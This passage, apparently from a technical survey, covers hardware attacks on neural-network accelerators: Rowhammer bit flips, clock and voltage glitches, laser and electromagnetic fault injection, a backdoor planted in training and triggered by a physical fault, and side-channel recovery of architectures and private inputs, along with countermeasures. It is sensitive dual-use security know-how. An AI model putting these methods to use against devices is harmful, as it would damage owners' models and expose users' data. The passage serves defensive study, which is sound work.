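NVIDIA broadened its advice in August 2026, after GPUThor. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA now advises operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU (a unit that limits which host memory a device can reach), watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. A driver update does not fully solve the problem. The IOMMU protects the host computer but not weights stored in the GPU's own memory.

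### Where the attacks stop working

A card's vulnerability depends heavily on its type of memory. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. CyberInsider (2026) reports a similar statement from NVIDIA about GDDR6X and HBM2e, the stacked memory in some data-centre GPUs. GPUThor also failed on several GDDR6 cards, including newer ones. These failures are weak evidence of safety, because a better attack may succeed where an earlier one failed. On the A6000, for example, GPUHammer's method produced 22 flips and GPUThor's produced more than 57,000.

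Whether customers share a GPU matters as much as its memory type. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can divide their memory so that different customers never use the same bank, and confidential-computing mode assigns a whole GPU to one customer. Lin and colleagues expect either arrangement to stop one customer from using their attack to flip bits in another's weights. An unshared GPU is still at risk if its owner runs untrusted programs on it.

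An attacker can't run a hammering program on a camera that runs only its manufacturer's software, unless they have already broken in some other way. Phones and cars that run other companies' apps are more exposed, particularly if the apps and the NPU share DRAM. The low Rowhammer threshold of LPDDR4 is another concern. But the accuracy losses on real hardware described here come from a workstation GPU, and it remains uncertain how easily an app could damage the weights of an embedded NPU.

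### Protecting the weights

The most direct defence is to prevent the flips. Refresh management gives the memory extra time to refresh threatened rows after many activations in a bank. Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter, so decoys cannot hide the row that the attacker is hammering. Both must be built into the memory hardware, so owners cannot add them to existing cards. Lin and colleagues suggest that refresh management may be one reason GPUThor failed on some newer memory.

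Software can make the attack harder by waiting before reusing released memory, or by reusing it in random order, so that the attacker can no longer easily place the victim's weights on a weak cell. This wastes some memory. Operators can also watch the number of errors that ECC corrects. Neutrons cause few of these errors, so a sudden burst suggests hammering, although the counter on the tested A6000 became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

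Another approach is to check the weights while the network is in use. A simple way is to store the sum of a group of weights and recalculate it from time to time. The weights 5, 70 and −7 add up to 68. If one flip turns 5 into 69, the sum becomes 132 and no longer matches the stored value. But an attacker who can also flip the bit worth 64 in 70 turns it into 6, which brings the sum back to 68. Two random flips would rarely cancel out like this, so the check works well against accidents. Detecting an attacker who can choose several flips requires an authentication tag, which nobody can forge without a secret key.

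Limiting the values that weights can take reduces the harm from flips that still get through. If all of a network's floating-point weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, their top exponent bits are 0, and the accelerator could treat this bit as 0 whatever the memory contains. That would have neutralised both of GPUHammer's damaging flips, and no single flip could raise a weight's magnitude to 2 or more. An attacker would have to search for critical bits, as with 8-bit weights.

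Training has been less successful as a defence. Rakin and colleagues trained a network using both its normal weights and a version with one damaging bit flip per batch of images, but the network became no more resistant. They attribute this to the size of the search space, since some of the 93 million bits always remain vulnerable. Reducing the weights from eight bits to six or four did not consistently raise the number of flips an attack needed either.

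All these protections for weights leave the rest of memory exposed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipped a bit in the program code that runs the network instead of in the model. The attack evaded the known defences because they examine the model, which had not changed.

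## Glitches, pulses and lasers: fault injection on embedded devices

Rowhammer is hard to use against a camera that runs only its manufacturer's software. But someone with physical access to the camera can disturb its chip by tampering with the clock or power supply, or by aiming an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at the chip. These are intended threats through hardware, and they work even if the device's software has no flaws.

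### Storing a value too early

A chip's clock divides its work into steps. At each tick, registers store the values at their inputs, and new signals start travelling through the logic gates towards the next registers. A signal has to arrive slightly before the next tick, because a register needs a steady input for a short period called the setup time. The condition for a correct result is therefore

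path delay + setup time ≤ clock period

Suppose a multiply-accumulate unit has a clock period of 10 nanoseconds. Its slowest path takes 8.5 nanoseconds and the setup time is 0.5, which leaves 1 nanosecond to spare. If an attacker shortens one clock period to 8 nanoseconds, the register may store an old or half-finished value, because the path and setup together need 9. Briefly lowering the supply voltage can cause the same fault, because gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the path becomes 15 per cent slower, it takes about 9.8 nanoseconds, and with the setup time the total is 10.3, which exceeds the normal period.

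Engineers call such a brief disturbance a glitch. Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues showed experimentally that tampering with a chip's clock, supply voltage or temperature causes faults through the same mechanism in all three cases (*Investigation of timing constraints violation as a fault injection means*, 2012). *SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault injection, hypothesizes that in a voltage glitch, a register that receives its input too late may hover between 0 and 1 before it settles.

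Timing faults can easily hit important bits. In a simple adder, carries move from the lowest bit to the highest, as in addition by hand, so the highest bits settle last and are the most likely to be wrong when the clock tick comes early. Lee and colleagues cite an attack on an FPGA accelerator in which glitches in 0.1 per cent of clock cycles significantly lowered accuracy, although the attacker knew nothing about the network. ResNet-50 needs about 3.7 billion multiplications per image, which take at least 1.8 million cycles on an accelerator with 2,048 multipliers, so even 0.1 per cent would mean about 1,800 glitches per image.

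When several cloud customers share an FPGA, an attacker can also cause voltage glitches remotely by loading a circuit that disturbs the common power supply. This is a software attack, like power measurement on a shared FPGA.

### Pulses and lasers

In an electromagnetic attack, a short pulse through a small coil close to the chip induces currents in the chip's wiring. Nabhan, Dutertre and Rigaud (2023), in *A Tale of Two Models*, traced the resulting faults in an FPGA to two parts of the wiring. When the clock ran fast, the pulse mainly disturbed the power network and slowed the logic. At lower speeds, it disturbed the clock distribution network. Both effects break the timing condition. Pulses can also flip bits in memory.

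A laser frees electric charge in the silicon, much as the fragments from a neutron strike do, but the attacker chooses where and when. The attacker normally has to open the chip's packaging first.

| Method | What it affects | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock or voltage glitch | Large parts of the chip at once | Contact with the clock or power supply | Low |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The area near the coil | A position close to the chip | Low to moderate |
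| Laser | As little as one bit | An opened package | High |

### One pulse at a commercial accelerator

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is an accelerator that plugs into a USB port. For *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, researchers removed its casing, searched for sensitive spots on the chip and fired single pulses at one of them. They tested three image classifiers, with the pulse arriving either during inference or while the stick was idle with the model already loaded. The table shows the outcomes of 256 trials in each case, with 512 images per trial:

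| Network and moment of the pulse | No change | Small change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell from 71–78 per cent to 5 per cent or less and stayed there until the host computer reloaded the model. The stick reported no error. A pulse could do this to an idle device, so checking the model only when it loads is not enough. The host cannot read the weights back from the stick, but it could catch most collapses by running canary inputs regularly.

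The position of the coil mattered a great deal. At the chosen spot, 18 to 29 per cent of pulses at the idle stick caused a collapse, compared with 3 of 2,750 pulses at random positions. But the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave. In 12 of the 22 ResNet-50 collapses for which the full output was recorded, the network gave every image the same class, and that class varied from one collapse to the next although the pulses were identical.

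The exact rates may not apply to other sticks, because the researchers tested only one. They also did not run an equally long test without pulses, though accuracy was stable in their daily checks.

### From skipped instructions to copied weights

In *DeepLaser* (2018), Breier, Hou and colleagues reported the first physical fault attack on a neural network. They opened an 8-bit microcontroller of the kind found on Arduino boards and fired a laser at it while it ran a small network. A microcontroller is a general-purpose processor, not an accelerator, but many embedded devices use one to run small networks.

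The laser made the processor skip single instructions in the activation functions. With one instruction missing, ReLU returned zero for every input. In the sigmoid function, which produces values between 0 and 1, the processor skipped a change of sign, so an output of 0.9 became 0.1.

Breier and colleagues then simulated the same faults in larger networks that classify handwritten digits. To change the output more than half the time, an attacker had to disturb at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer with sigmoid activations and three quarters with ReLU. In a layer of 20 ReLU neurons, that means 15 well-timed faults per output.

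Faults can also reveal a network's weights. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method that attackers use against cryptographic keys. The method uses a laser to force a chosen bit to 1 as a microcontroller reads it from flash memory, which changes nothing if the bit was already 1.

Forcing the top bit of an 8-bit weight to 1 turns a weight of +5 into −123, which may change the network's output. If the weight is already −123, neither it nor the output changes. A changed output therefore proves that the bit was 0, while an unchanged output suggests that it was 1.

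The suggestion can be wrong, because the rounding and clipping that protect the network from errors caused by neutrons also hide many errors from an attacker. Hector and colleagues therefore designed inputs that made errors more visible. With about 1,500 of these inputs, they recovered at least 90 per cent of the top bits in a typical image network. Using those bits and only 8 per cent of the original training data, they trained a copy almost as accurate as the original.

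The attacker has to know the network's architecture, see its output scores and own an identical device for practice. Hector and colleagues simulated the extraction, but they cite laser experiments on real microcontrollers in which forcing a chosen bit to 1 worked every time. The attack could still require too many faults to be practical. For a hypothetical network with 100,000 weights, trying every weight with all 1,500 inputs would take 150 million runs, or about 17 days at 100 runs a second. The attacker would need fewer runs in practice, because they can move on to the next weight as soon as the output changes.

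### A fault that triggers a backdoor

Most physical attacks on neural networks have been crude. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) lists 17 earlier attacks. Fifteen aimed to cause wrong answers and two to extract the model. In one of the 17, a clock glitch cut short the last step of the calculation, so the network assigned every input to the same class. Hommes and colleagues instead combined a fault with a backdoor, which let them choose the wrong answer in advance.

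In this attack, the attacker plants a backdoor before the device is in use, and a fault triggers it later without any change to the input. In Rowhammer backdoors, by contrast, the fault is a flipped bit that plants the backdoor, and a pattern in the input triggers it.

Hommes and colleagues ran 8-bit neural networks on microcontrollers with Arm's Cortex-M4 processor, which is common in embedded devices. The networks classified handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The fault changed one byte, either a pixel of the input or a value in a feature map (the array of numbers that one layer passes to the next). In the feature maps, the byte usually became 127, the largest signed 8-bit value.

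They planted the backdoor in two ways. In the first, they set the chosen value to 127 in a tenth of the training examples and labeled those examples with the target class, so that the network learned the connection. In the second, which needed no training data, they edited the weights by hand to create a path from the chosen byte to the score of the target class.

The attacker therefore needs access to the model before it reaches the device and an identical chip for studying the faults, and must later get close to the victim's device. The attacker also has to time the fault precisely. Hommes and colleagues made this easier by adding a signal to the device's code that marked the start of the targeted operation. A real attacker would have to work out the timing from power or electromagnetic measurements, which the researchers consider harder but feasible.

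The table shows how often a fault changed the byte as intended, and how many of four backdoor detectors flagged the model:

| Network and place of the fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch | Detectors that flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, input pixel | 34.3% | 32.2% | 4 of 4 |
| Digits, first layer | 20.2% | 99.9% | 3 of 4 |
| Digits, second layer | 17.8% | 100.0% | 1 of 4 |
| Photographs, second layer | 5.8% | 100.0% | 0 of 4 |

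In every test where the byte changed as intended, the network gave the attacker's answer. The same kind of fault did not affect the accuracy of a clean network. Without a fault, the retrained digit networks were 99.3 to 99.4 per cent accurate and the photograph networks 80.0 to 84.4 per cent. Hommes and colleagues report that these results are no worse than those of clean versions. The digit network with hand-edited weights scored 97.4 per cent.

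The voltage glitches might be less effective in a finished product, because Hommes and colleagues tested them on a board made for such experiments, and many ordinary boards have capacitors that steady the supply. They tested the pulses on an unmodified development board. At a success rate of 5.8 per cent, an attacker would need about 17 pulses on average. That is no obstacle if the device classifies the same scene repeatedly, but it is a serious one if the attacker has a single chance, as when a car passes a stop sign.

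The detectors mostly missed backdoors in the deeper layers because three of the four look for a trigger in the input. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that turns any image into a particular class. It found the planted pixel but missed the backdoors in the second layer. Hommes and colleagues adapted the detector STRIP by giving it the fault to test with. It then caught the backdoor almost every time, but it also rejected nearly all harmless inputs.

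Checking the calculation worked better. When copying pixels, the protected code read each value twice, added a different random number each time, subtracted it again and compared the results. Of 500 pulses, 21.4 per cent set off the alarm and none changed a pixel unnoticed, although the true rate of unnoticed changes could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Two well-timed faults could also defeat the check, but the test equipment could not fire quickly enough to produce them. Protecting multiplication in the same way turns one instruction into ten, which would make the network roughly ten times slower.

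This attack has two sources, software for the backdoor and hardware for the fault. Stopping either part prevents the attack, so a manufacturer that trains its own model and controls how it reaches the device does not need to detect the pulse.

### Sensors on the chip

Accelerator designers can detect faults with much less overhead than repeating every multiplication would add. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip from MIT and Northeastern University that does this. It has 16 processing elements and keeps its model in external memory. The team tested it with a network that recognises thumbprints, as a smart card might.

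The chip uses a parity check, which requires every weight to have an even number of 1s in binary. The weight 5 (00000101) already passes. The weight 4 (00000100) has only one 1, so the developer changes its lowest bit and stores 5 instead. No weight changes by more than one step, and the effect on accuracy is negligible.

Parity alone would miss an attacker who flips two bits in the same weight. The developer therefore encrypts the weights in groups of 64, taking the lowest bits of all 64 together, then the next bits, and so on. If an attacker changes any part of an encrypted group, decryption gives essentially random bits in one position of all 64 weights. Each weight then has an even chance of passing the parity check, and the chance that all of them pass is

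0.5⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in 18 billion billion

The parity bits replace existing bits, so the method needs almost no extra memory. Adding a separate 64-bit check value to each group would take 12.5 per cent more memory.

The encryption circuit also serves as a fault sensor. It keeps parity bits for its own internal values and runs while the network calculates. A pulse strong and broad enough to disturb the multiply-accumulate units will probably disturb the encryption circuit too. Its values then no longer match their parity bits, and the chip raises an alarm. It can repeat the calculation or, if errors persist, warn the user.

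Maji and colleagues made 100,000 attempts to cause errors in each of three targets, the model, the input and the calculation, and the chip detected all of them. The protection added 5.9 per cent to the chip's area and raised the energy per multiply-accumulate operation by 37 per cent, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules. At these rates, the arithmetic for one ResNet-50 image would take about 7.0 millijoules instead of 5.1. The journal version, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, adds clock glitches to the attacks.

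The sensor is less likely to detect a laser that hits a single multiply-accumulate unit and misses the encryption circuit. An attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer without triggering the alarm can instead trigger it repeatedly, so that the card never finishes its calculation. Stopping the calculation is a good outcome if a smart card has been stolen, but it could be dangerous in a car.

Designers can also use a separate sensor that monitors the clock. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) presents one that takes up 1,500 square micrometres and works at clock speeds from 2 megahertz to 1.26 gigahertz. It detected all twelve possible types of clock glitch, as well as timing faults caused by voltage, temperature and electromagnetic pulses.

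A fault-detection sensor can fail if its designer has misjudged how the faults arise. *Highlighting Two EM Fault Models While Analyzing a Digital Sensor Limitations* describes a sensor in an encryption circuit that caught electromagnetic faults at moderate clock speeds but began to miss them at higher speeds. Designers therefore need to test a sensor at every speed the accelerator will use.

### Who can reach the chip

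*FooBaR* (2021), a study of faults during training, acknowledges that researchers disagree about how practical these attacks are. The main objection is that anyone close enough to aim a pulse at a chip could do harm in simpler ways, such as covering a camera's lens or damaging a car's brakes. The experiments also took place under favourable conditions, with the casing removed, the chip opened or a timing signal added to the code.

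Tajik and Ganji reply that end users and competitors have physical access to the hardware in edge devices. This reply is strong when the attacker wants to steal the model, because a competitor can buy as many copies of a device as the attack requires, and one success is enough if they all contain the same weights.

Thieves may also want a particular wrong answer from a device they hold. A thief gains nothing by breaking a stolen smart card, but a fault that makes it accept the wrong thumbprint is very useful. A locked case offers little protection because the thief has as much time with the device as its owner would.

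The reply is weaker when the attacker wants to sabotage someone else's device. In the attack by Hommes and colleagues, the attacker has to tamper with the model and later get close to the device. Someone who can plant a backdoor could instead use a sticker as the trigger and never go near the chip. The fault trigger is harder to detect, but that advantage matters only if someone checks the model for backdoors.

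Equipment is also becoming easier to obtain. *FooBaR* notes that lasers are getting more affordable and that companies sell systems that take no special expertise to control. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) recommends including lasers in security tests because a sound test has to cover the worst case. Laser testing makes sense for a payment card or a device with a valuable model. For a cheap camera high on a wall, a sturdy case and regular test images are probably a better use of the money.

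## Reading a network from power and electromagnetic signals

Sensors that catch glitches and pulses can't detect an attacker who only measures a chip, because measuring changes nothing in it. The chip still gives the right answer on time, but the attacker may steal the owner's model or learn private information about its users. Although the leakage is unintended, using it to learn a secret is an attack.

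### Why power and time depend on the data

A logic gate draws a burst of current when its output changes from 0 to 1 or back, and much less when its output stays the same. A register that changes from 00000000 to 01111111 switches seven bits, so it draws more current than one that changes from 00000000 to 00000101, which switches two. The extra current slightly lowers the supply voltage and strengthens the electromagnetic field around the wiring. An attacker can pick up these changes with a probe on the power supply, a coil near the chip or, on a shared FPGA, a circuit that senses the voltage.

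Running time leaks information too. Suppose a layer slides a square filter over a 28-by-28-pixel image. A 3-by-3 filter fits in 26 × 26 positions and needs nine multiplications at each, or 6,084 in total. A 5-by-5 filter needs 14,400 and a 7-by-7 filter needs 23,716. An attacker who can see when the layer starts and stops can often tell which of the three filters it uses.

### How correlation analysis finds a weight

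Suppose an accelerator multiplies a secret weight by a known input and stores the product in a register that held zero. The number of bits that switch is then the number of 1s in the product. The attacker runs the chip with several inputs and records the power each time. For every possible weight, the attacker then calculates the products, counts their 1s and checks how closely the counts follow the measurements. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

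r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here hᵢ is the predicted number of switching bits in run i, pᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if power rises exactly in step with the prediction and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The table shows a made-up example with four inputs and three guesses:

| Input | Measured power | 1s in product if weight is 3 | If weight is 5 | If weight is 7 |
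|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 48 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | −0.175 | 0.996 | 0.760 |

For a weight of 5, the predictions average 3.5 and the measurements average 35, so the formula gives 44 / √(5 × 390), or about 0.996. The attacker keeps 5 as the best guess.

The wrong guess of 7 also scores fairly high, because four runs are too few to rule out a chance match. More runs would lower its score but would not separate 5 from 10. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so both weights give products with the same number of 1s. To tell them apart, the attacker has to examine another value that depends on the weight, such as the running sum after the next addition.

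The method is powerful because it handles one weight at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so a layer with 100 weights requires 25,600 guesses. Guessing the whole layer at once would mean choosing among 256¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Besides the weights, an attacker can target the network's architecture or a user's input. The architecture affects the overall shape of a trace (the record of power or radiation over time), so an attacker may be able to infer the architecture from a single run. A user's input changes with every run, so the attacker usually can't average many measurements of the same input. Attackers therefore often use their own copy of the device, where they know the inputs, to train a neural network to interpret the traces.

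### Recovering the architecture

In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay ran the smallest version of NVIDIA's open accelerator design on an FPGA, with Linux running in the background. This version can apply eight filters at once, so a layer with 20 filters runs in three batches of eight, eight and four. Each batch is visible in the power trace, and the height of the signal shows how many filters are active. In the trace of a layer with 500 outputs, they counted 62 long peaks for eight outputs each and a short one for the remaining four.

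They trained neural networks to read such patterns, then tested them on the first layers of LeNet. The networks identified the filter size in all 100 traces and the stride (how far the filter moves at each step) in 98. The lowest score was 95 per cent, for telling whether a pooling layer, which shrinks the data, keeps the average or the maximum of neighbouring values. These scores are high partly because there were only three possible filter sizes, and random guessing would get the type of pooling right half the time.

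In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU and considered many more possibilities, with 5,528 configurations for each layer covering its type, size and other settings. Two layers together have about 30.6 million combinations, too many to record in advance, so they worked through the network one layer at a time. They ran every candidate for the first layer on the TPU, compared each candidate's electromagnetic trace with the victim's by Pearson correlation, and kept the best match. They then fixed that layer and tried every candidate for the second.

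On 18 published models, the attack recovered an average of 99.91 per cent of the settings. In MobileNet V2, the only error among 308 settings was a layer size of 963 instead of 965. The attack takes about three hours per layer, or a little over nine days for the 75 layers of the ResNet-50 tested.

The attacker needs physical access to the device and must be able to run other models on it. Kurian and colleagues also removed the cooling fan and heat sink to get closer to the chip. The accuracy figure leaves out the difficult step of identifying some connections between layers. All but one of the models contain layers that combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the trace does not directly show where the second output comes from. Kurian and colleagues assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly. A wrong guess did not spoil the recovery of later layers, but the copied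 network would be wired differently from the original.

The main evidence from FPGAs is Meyers's Karlsruhe thesis, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026). The victim and the attacker share one FPGA but have no data connection, as two customers of a cloud service might. The attacker's sensor, a time-to-digital converter, sends a signal down a chain of gates and records how far it gets in a fixed time. When the accelerator draws more current, the voltage drops, the gates slow down (as in a voltage glitch), and the signal passes through fewer of them.

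Meyers built the accelerators with FINN, a tool from the chip maker Xilinx that gives each layer its own circuit. When a network is too large for the FPGA, FINN folds it, so each physical unit calculates several neurons in turn. A layer of 64 neurons folded four times has only 16 units, so the trace does not directly reveal the number of neurons in the layer. A classifier trained on unfolded layers classified folded layers on a second board correctly only 44 per cent of the time.

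Identifying the folding factor first solved the problem. On the second board, a new classifier identified the factor correctly 98 to 100 per cent of the time at room temperature, and at least 93 per cent of the time between 0 and 70 °C. When the factor was known to be four, another classifier always found the number of neurons, although it only had to choose among 16, 20, 32 and 64. Folding therefore offers little protection, but these tests don't show that an attacker could recover an arbitrary layer size.

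### Recovering images and speech

To recover images, Meyers and colleagues recorded traces for known pictures on one board and trained a generative network to turn each trace back into its picture. They then used it on traces of new pictures from another board. To judge the results, they gave the recovered pictures to an ordinary classifier and counted how many it recognised. The table gives the better result of two ways of training the generator:

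| Pictures and victim | Originals recognised | Recovered pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, second small board, 25 °C | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Digits, second small board, 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Digits, small board, retrained network | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Clothing, small board, 25 °C | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| Digits, second large board | 98.9% | 55.1% |
| Digits, large board used for training | 98.9% | 73.0% |

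Temperature made little difference, and the attack still worked when the victim's network had different weights. Moving to another copy of the board had a larger effect, lowering recognition from 73.0 to 55.1 per cent on the large board.

A high recognition rate does not prove that the pictures are accurate. A generator that drew a standard 4 whenever it detected a 4 would score well without copying anyone's handwriting. Meyers also compared the structure of the pictures with the originals, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical. The best average was 0.62 for digits and 0.38 for clothing. The attack recovers more than the class of a digit, but these are simple grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and the clothing results suggest that detailed photographs would be much harder to recover.

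Speech is a harder test. Meyers used one-second recordings of 35 words, converted to spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. Each spectrogram has 6,480 values, about eight times as many as a digit picture. The attack used more sensitive sensors, which measure delays in the FPGA's ordinary wiring. It worked with a single trace per recording, and a second network sharpened the result.

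On a small board, the victim's own network recognised 81.0 per cent of the recovered recordings, compared with 92.2 per cent of the originals and 2.9 per cent by chance. On the large board, it recognised 62.7 per cent of the recovered recordings. People could understand the words in the recovered recordings. The attack was much less successful against a network that takes the raw sound wave as input, with recognition of at most 35.8 per cent.

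An eavesdropper would also meet words that were not in the training data. Meyers repeated the training seven times, each time leaving out five of the 35 words, and recognition over all 35 averaged 74.4 per cent. That average includes the 30 words used in each training run. If the attack recognised those as well as before, it recognised only about a third of the new ones. The thesis does not describe a separate victim board for speech, so the evidence that the attack works on other devices is weaker than for images.

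These experiments used FPGAs, but dedicated embedded chips also leak inputs. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues again used a generative network to reconstruct images, working from the electromagnetic signal of Google's Edge TPU. They did this for several architectures. Someone with physical access to an Edge TPU in a door camera or medical device could recover faces or scans this way.

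A network's output is usually harder to recover than its input because the output has only a weak effect on power use. But a malicious developer can strengthen this effect by training the network to use distinct amounts of power for different outputs. Meyers did this without changing the hardware and made the outputs up to 33 per cent easier to recover.

### Why an exact copy is hard to steal

Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Kurian and colleagues tried to recover weights. Earlier researchers did so on microcontrollers, which perform one operation at a time, so each multiplication appears at a separate point in the trace. In an accelerator, many units switch at once, and the attacker measures their combined signal.

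The effect on correlation analysis is easy to estimate. If n units switch independently and equally strongly, even a perfect prediction for one of them has a correlation with the total of only

r = 1 / √n

For eight units, r is about 0.35, and for a 64-by-64 grid of multipliers, the size that Kurian and colleagues assume for the Edge TPU, it is about 0.016. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with 1/r², so the larger grid would take about 500 times as many, before counting any other noise.

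Errors also accumulate from layer to layer, because the attacker needs the outputs of each layer to predict what happens in the next. An attack that got 99.9 per cent of ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters right would still leave about 25,600 wrong. Gupta and colleagues report that an electromagnetic attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick found some correlation with the weights but could not recover them all. If the weights cross an unencrypted memory bus, reading them there is likely to be easier than recovering them from power or electromagnetic signals.

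A thief may not need an exact copy. Gupta and colleagues point out that someone who knows the architecture can train a similar network with less data and time. If the thief is unsure whether a layer uses average or maximum pooling, they can train both versions and keep the better one. The laser attack by Hector and colleagues relied on the same idea.

The value of a recovered architecture depends on the product. Many companies use a published design such as MobileNet and put their effort into the training data, so the attack mainly reveals which design they chose. The attack does more harm to a company that developed its own architecture. An approximate copy of the network is of limited use for planning a Rowhammer attack, because a network trained separately would probably have different critical bits.

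### Masking, hiding and shuffling

Masking splits each secret value into random shares, so that no single share reveals anything about it. Suppose that a chip keeps only the last three digits of every number and has to multiply an input of 100 by 5. It picks a random number, say 742, as the first share. The second share is 358, because 742 + 358 = 1,100, which ends in 100. The chip multiplies each share separately:

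- 742 × 5 = 3,710, which ends in 710
- 358 × 5 = 1,790, which ends in 790

The results add up to 1,500, and the last three digits, 500, are the correct answer. The chip picks new shares for every run, so the power it uses to process either share alone is unrelated to the input. An attacker can still combine the signals from both shares, but needs many more measurements to do so. Real hardware does the same with binary digits and can also mask the weights.

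ReLU can't be computed on each share separately, as multiplication and addition can, because whether a number is negative depends on both shares together. Adding the shares to check the sign would expose the secret, so the chip needs special circuits for this step. Meyers cites a design that masks an entire network and uses almost six times the resources of the unprotected one, which is more than most embedded devices have available.

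Hiding makes the values' effect on power harder to see without changing the values themselves. It either keeps the total power steady or adds noise. Attackers can average out random noise, but if the noise doubles, they need about four times as many measurements. Meyers cites a hiding method for shared FPGAs that needs at least twice the original resources and that nobody had yet tested on neural networks.

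Shuffling randomizes the order of operations. A sum of 64 products is the same in any order, so the chip can calculate the products in a new order each time. The attacker then doesn't know which moment in the trace belongs to which weight. The attacker can respond by adding up the power over all 64 moments, but the other 63 products add noise, so the attack needs about 64 times as many measurements.

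Masking and shuffling do little to protect the architecture. As Gupta and colleagues note, masking conceals values but not the number or type of layers, and the layers have to run in sequence because each needs the output of the one before. Hiding the architecture requires changing the pattern of work visible in the signals. Kurian and colleagues suggest inserting dummy operations at random points or running other tasks at the same time. They did not test either method, and both would use extra time or energy.

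Another option is to train the network to leak less, which needs no extra hardware. Meyers and colleagues first trained a model to predict the power trace from an image and a set of weights. They then retrained the victim's network to classify images correctly while keeping the predicted trace the same for every image. The share of recovered digits that a classifier recognised fell from 38.7 to 22.1 per cent, while the network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so some information still leaks. The protection suits devices that lack the resources for masking, but it would not be enough for medical images.

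### Using the same signal to monitor the chip

A chip's power use can also reveal that something has gone wrong. Meyers used on-chip voltage sensors to spot inputs unlike anything in the training data, for which a network may give a confident but meaningless answer. The monitor compares the sensor trace with a threshold and can raise an alarm before the network finishes.

For a network that reads digits, Meyers set the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal digits passed. At that setting, the monitor let through no images of random noise, 13 per cent of photographs, 31 per cent of clothing pictures and 67 per cent of distorted digits. The monitor did poorly on distorted digits, but the software checks it was compared with did worse, letting through at least 86 per cent of them. For a network trained on colour photographs, the best software checks did better than the monitor on two of four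 test sets.

The sensors and detection logic took up less than one per cent of the FPGA, but they used 0.29 watts, compared with 0.93 for the accelerator. That is a considerable addition for a battery-powered device.

The same sensors can detect hardware faults, since wrong weights change which bits switch. At 30 images a second, the monitor took 0.37 seconds to detect flips in five per cent of a traffic-sign network's weights. It could not detect flips in one per cent of the weights within an acceptable time, but these lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

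The monitor is useful against widespread damage but not against a careful attacker. In a digit network, it detected flips in one per cent of the weights, or about 3,300 flips. The bit-flip attacks described earlier needed fewer than 20, which the monitor would almost certainly miss.

Power measurements can also help an owner recognise a stolen model. For each of ten networks, Meyers generated 128 unusual inputs designed to make that network use either a lot of power or very little. When the chip ran the network they were designed for, 91 to 100 per cent of the measurements matched the prediction, compared with at most 70 per cent for the other networks. The owner needs a sensor on the chip that runs the suspect model, but does not need to see the model's answers.

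That requirement points to a risk in all these monitors. A sensor precise enough to detect a fault may also reveal a user's picture. Designers should therefore let other software read the alarm but not the raw measurements.

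## Hardware Trojans in accelerator chips

A hardware Trojan is an intentional threat that someone builds into an accelerator before delivery, so the attacker may never need to go near the delivered device. Rowhammer, glitches and power measurement instead target a chip that its makers built as designed.

### Who can alter a circuit

Designers describe an accelerator in a kind of programming language for circuits and usually add ready-made blocks from other companies. Software translates the description into logic gates, a step called synthesis, and then into a layout. A factory, often in another country, makes the chip from the layout. For an FPGA, the software instead produces a configuration file that arranges the circuits of a finished chip.

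An attacker can insert a Trojan at any of these steps. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) names the designer, the supplier of a ready-made block, someone who intercepts the design files in transit, and the factory as possible sources of a Trojan. One dishonest party is often enough to insert one. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) adds the design software, because anyone who controls part of it can insert a circuit into the designs it generates. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) notes that a government could also press a factory or designer to alter chips meant for export.

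These attackers differ in what they know about the network. A supplier that adapts a customer's network to its own accelerator has both the weights and the circuit. A factory that makes a general-purpose accelerator may finish the chip before anyone has trained the network that will run on it.

### Triggers and payloads

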